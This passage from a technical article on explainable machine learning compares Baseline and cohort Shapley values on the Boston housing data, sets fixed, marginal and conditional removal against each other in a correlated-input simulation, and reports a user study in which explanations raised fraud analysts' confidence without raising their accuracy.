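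Some inputs in these data depend strongly on each other. For example, some neighbourhoods have a high crime rate and others have a high share of land zoned for large plots, but none has both. Hybrid points need not follow such patterns. At one hybrid point far from any real neighbourhood, the model predicted 14.17, which is 14.21 below its prediction for the target. That difference is 95% of the whole gap of 14.95.

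Baseline Shapley ranked the crime rate as the most important input, and Mase and colleagues attribute this to the prediction of 14.17. The training data contained no similar neighbourhoods, so the model was extrapolating. Mase and colleagues chose this target because some of its hybrids would be far from the data. They didn't search for the worst case, and many other rows have the same problem.

They also measured how often mixing the columns produces an unrealistic row. They counted a row as realistic if at least one actual row was similar to it on every input. When they drew each of the 13 inputs independently from its own column, only about 13% of the rows were realistic, compared with more than 90% of held-out real rows. For Titanic passengers, with six inputs and weaker patterns, 86% were realistic, compared with 90% to 96% of held-out rows. The size of the problem therefore depends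 on the data, and an analyst can check it before computing any scores.

### Cohort Shapley

Mase and colleagues propose cohort Shapley, which uses only observed rows. For each input, the analyst decides which rows count as similar to the target. For the Boston data, two values were similar if they differed by less than a tenth of the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles. The cohort for a set $u$ contains every row that is similar to the target on all the inputs in $u$, whatever its other values. The worth of $u$ is

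$$\operatorname{val}(u)=\bar y_u-\bar y,$$

where $\bar y_u$ is the average prediction in the cohort and $\bar y$ is the average over all rows. The Shapley formula then turns these worths into scores as usual. Learning more about the target narrows the cohort, and an input gets credit if narrowing on it changes the average.

Take ten rows with two binary inputs. Four rows are $(1,1)$, four are $(0,0)$, one is $(1,0)$ and one is $(0,1)$. The model is $f(x)=x_1$ and the target is $(1,1)$. The overall average is 0.5. Among rows with $x_1=1$ the average is 1, and among rows with $x_2=1$ it is 0.8. With both inputs fixed it is 1. The scores are

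$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0.5+0.2)=0.35,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.3+0)=0.15.$$

The model never uses $x_2$, yet $x_2$ gets 30% of the credit because it helps to predict $x_1$.

The same thing happened in the Boston data. The crime rate became one of the least important inputs, and the three highest scores went to the number of rooms, the zoning for large plots and the share of lower-status residents. The model used zoning little or not at all, and zoning's Baseline Shapley score was zero. But neighbourhoods zoned for large plots rarely have many lower-status residents, so narrowing the cohort on zoning also narrowed it on the share of lower-status residents, which the model did use.

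Cohort Shapley can give race a nonzero score even if a lender's training data didn't include it, which an auditor looking for indirect discrimination may want. Mase and colleagues warn, however, that a high score is a reason to investigate and not proof of discrimination.

Cohort Shapley also gives two identical inputs the same score if the analyst uses the same similarity rule for both. With Baseline Shapley, the split between them depends on which one the model uses, and that can change with the random training seed. Cohort scores, however, depend on how the analyst defines similarity, and a narrow cohort may contain very few rows. Cohort Shapley needs no model evaluations beyond the predictions for the existing rows. Computing its scores for all 506 neighbourhoods took 24 minutes, compared with 158 minutes for Baseline Shapley.

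### A simulation with correlated inputs

Cohort Shapley approximates conditional removal, which averages over the missing inputs given the known ones. Marginal removal instead draws the missing inputs from the data without regard to the known ones, and fixed removal uses a single anchor. Fumagalli and colleagues compared all three on the four-input model described earlier,

$$f(x)=2(x_1+x_2+x_3)+x_1x_2(1+x_3),$$

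which ignores $x_4$. The inputs were normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair had the same correlation: 0, 0.5 or 0.9. The target was $(1,1,1,1)$. Calculating the effects directly from this formula, with the fixed anchor at zero, gives the following values. Those for $x_2$ equal those for $x_1$.

| Removal | Correlation | Pure effects of $x_1,x_3,x_4$ | Shapley values of $x_1,x_3,x_4$ | Full effects of $x_1,x_3,x_4$ |
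| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three rules | 0 | 2, 2, 0 | 2.83, 2.33, 0 | 4, 3, 0 |
| Fixed | 0.5 or 0.9 | 2, 2, 0 | 2.83, 2.33, 0 | 4, 3, 0 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 2, 2.5, 0 | 2.58, 2.33, 0 | 4, 3, 0 |
| Marginal | 0.9 | 2, 2.9, 0 | 2.38, 2.33, 0 | 4, 3, 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 4.5, 4.5, 3.5 | 2.16, 2.01, 1.18 | 1, 0.75, 0 |
| Conditional | 0.9 | 6.5, 6.5, 6.37 | 1.81, 1.79, 1.68 | 0.14, 0.11, 0 |

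The removal rules agree when the inputs are uncorrelated, because the function is multilinear and the anchor is at the mean. Correlation does not affect fixed removal. It affects marginal removal slightly, because marginal removal keeps the correlations among the removed inputs. For example, the average of $x_1x_2$ equals their correlation, so moving $x_3$ from 0, its average, to 1 adds this amount through the term $x_1x_2x_3$.

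Conditional removal changes much more. At a correlation of 0.9, the unused input receives 24% of the total Shapley credit, nearly as much as each of the other three inputs. Its full effect is still zero because it adds nothing once the others are known. Comparing pure and full effects can therefore reveal an input that receives credit only through correlation, but here the full effects of the inputs the model uses are also close to zero.

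The simulation used the true conditional distribution, which an analyst with real data would have to estimate. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that two software packages provide no confidence intervals with established guarantees for conditional importance scores. It develops such intervals for scores that describe the model as a whole.

### True to the model or true to the data

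Researchers disagree about which removal rule an explanation should use. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the two positions with labels that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020. An explanation is "true to the model" if it credits only inputs that the model uses, and "true to the data" if it reflects the correlations among the inputs.

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every row of the data. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $10x_1-9x_2$ then make the same prediction for every real case. Explaining $(1,1)$ against $(0,0)$ with fixed removal gives scores of $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(10,-9)$, respectively. Conditional removal gives the two inputs equal scores in all three models, because knowing either input reveals the other.

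For someone who wants an explanation to be true to the model, the three models are different. If a sensor fails or an applicant learns to manipulate one input, the two values may differ, and at $(1,0)$ the outputs would be 1, 0 and 10. An engineer needs to know about the third model's behavior before that happens, and conditional scores would hide it. Fixed removal also shows what the program returns when someone changes one value and leaves the rest alone.

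The opposing argument is that an explanation of actual predictions shouldn't depend on combinations of inputs that never occur. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) points out that marginal removal routinely evaluates such combinations, and *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that fixed and marginal removal put too much weight on a model's algebra and too little on the statistical structure of the data. According to *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, marginal scores can mislead when inputs are highly dependent. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* considers extrapolation a drawback when the user wants to know which inputs carry information about the prediction.

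The two sides are mostly answering different questions, and the Boston example fits this reading. The high score for crime may describe the fitted model correctly, since the model did return 14.17 at the hybrid point, but it is poor evidence about house prices because no data support that prediction. Conditional scores, by contrast, describe what can be learned about the prediction from the inputs, but can't show whether the model uses them. Neither rule can be used to predict what would happen if a change in an applicant's income also changed their savings and debt, which would require a causal model.

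Fixed and marginal removal need a model that the analyst can run on new inputs, so an auditor who has only a table of past cases and predictions can't use either. *ExplainerPFN* is designed for this situation.

It isn't always clear whether published scores are conditional or marginal. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional form standard, but the widely used KernelSHAP program draws missing inputs from their marginal distribution by default. Two reports of "SHAP values" for the same prediction can therefore measure different things.

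### Effects on the people who use the explanations

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether these choices matter to users. They compared eight versions of Shapley values, including ones with zero and mean anchors and ones with marginal, conditional and contrasting-case removal. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, some with an explanation and some without.

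No version of the explanation reliably improved the accuracy of users' decisions, but several made users more confident. Compared with no explanation, the odds of reporting higher confidence rose by 58% with conditional removal, 55% with generated contrasting cases and 49% with a mean anchor. Users who become more confident without becoming more accurate may rely too much on the model.

Of the eight versions, people found explanations with a zero anchor the least clear, although these had the best deletion score. Drawing each missing input independently from its own column produced the explanations people found clearest, even though this method ignores every correlation in the data.

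To produce explanations quickly, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a network to predict the Shapley values instead of computing them each time. The network was least accurate for the two versions that raised confidence most. It identified the most important input about 63% of the time for conditional removal and 53% for contrasting cases, compared with 80% or more for the other versions.
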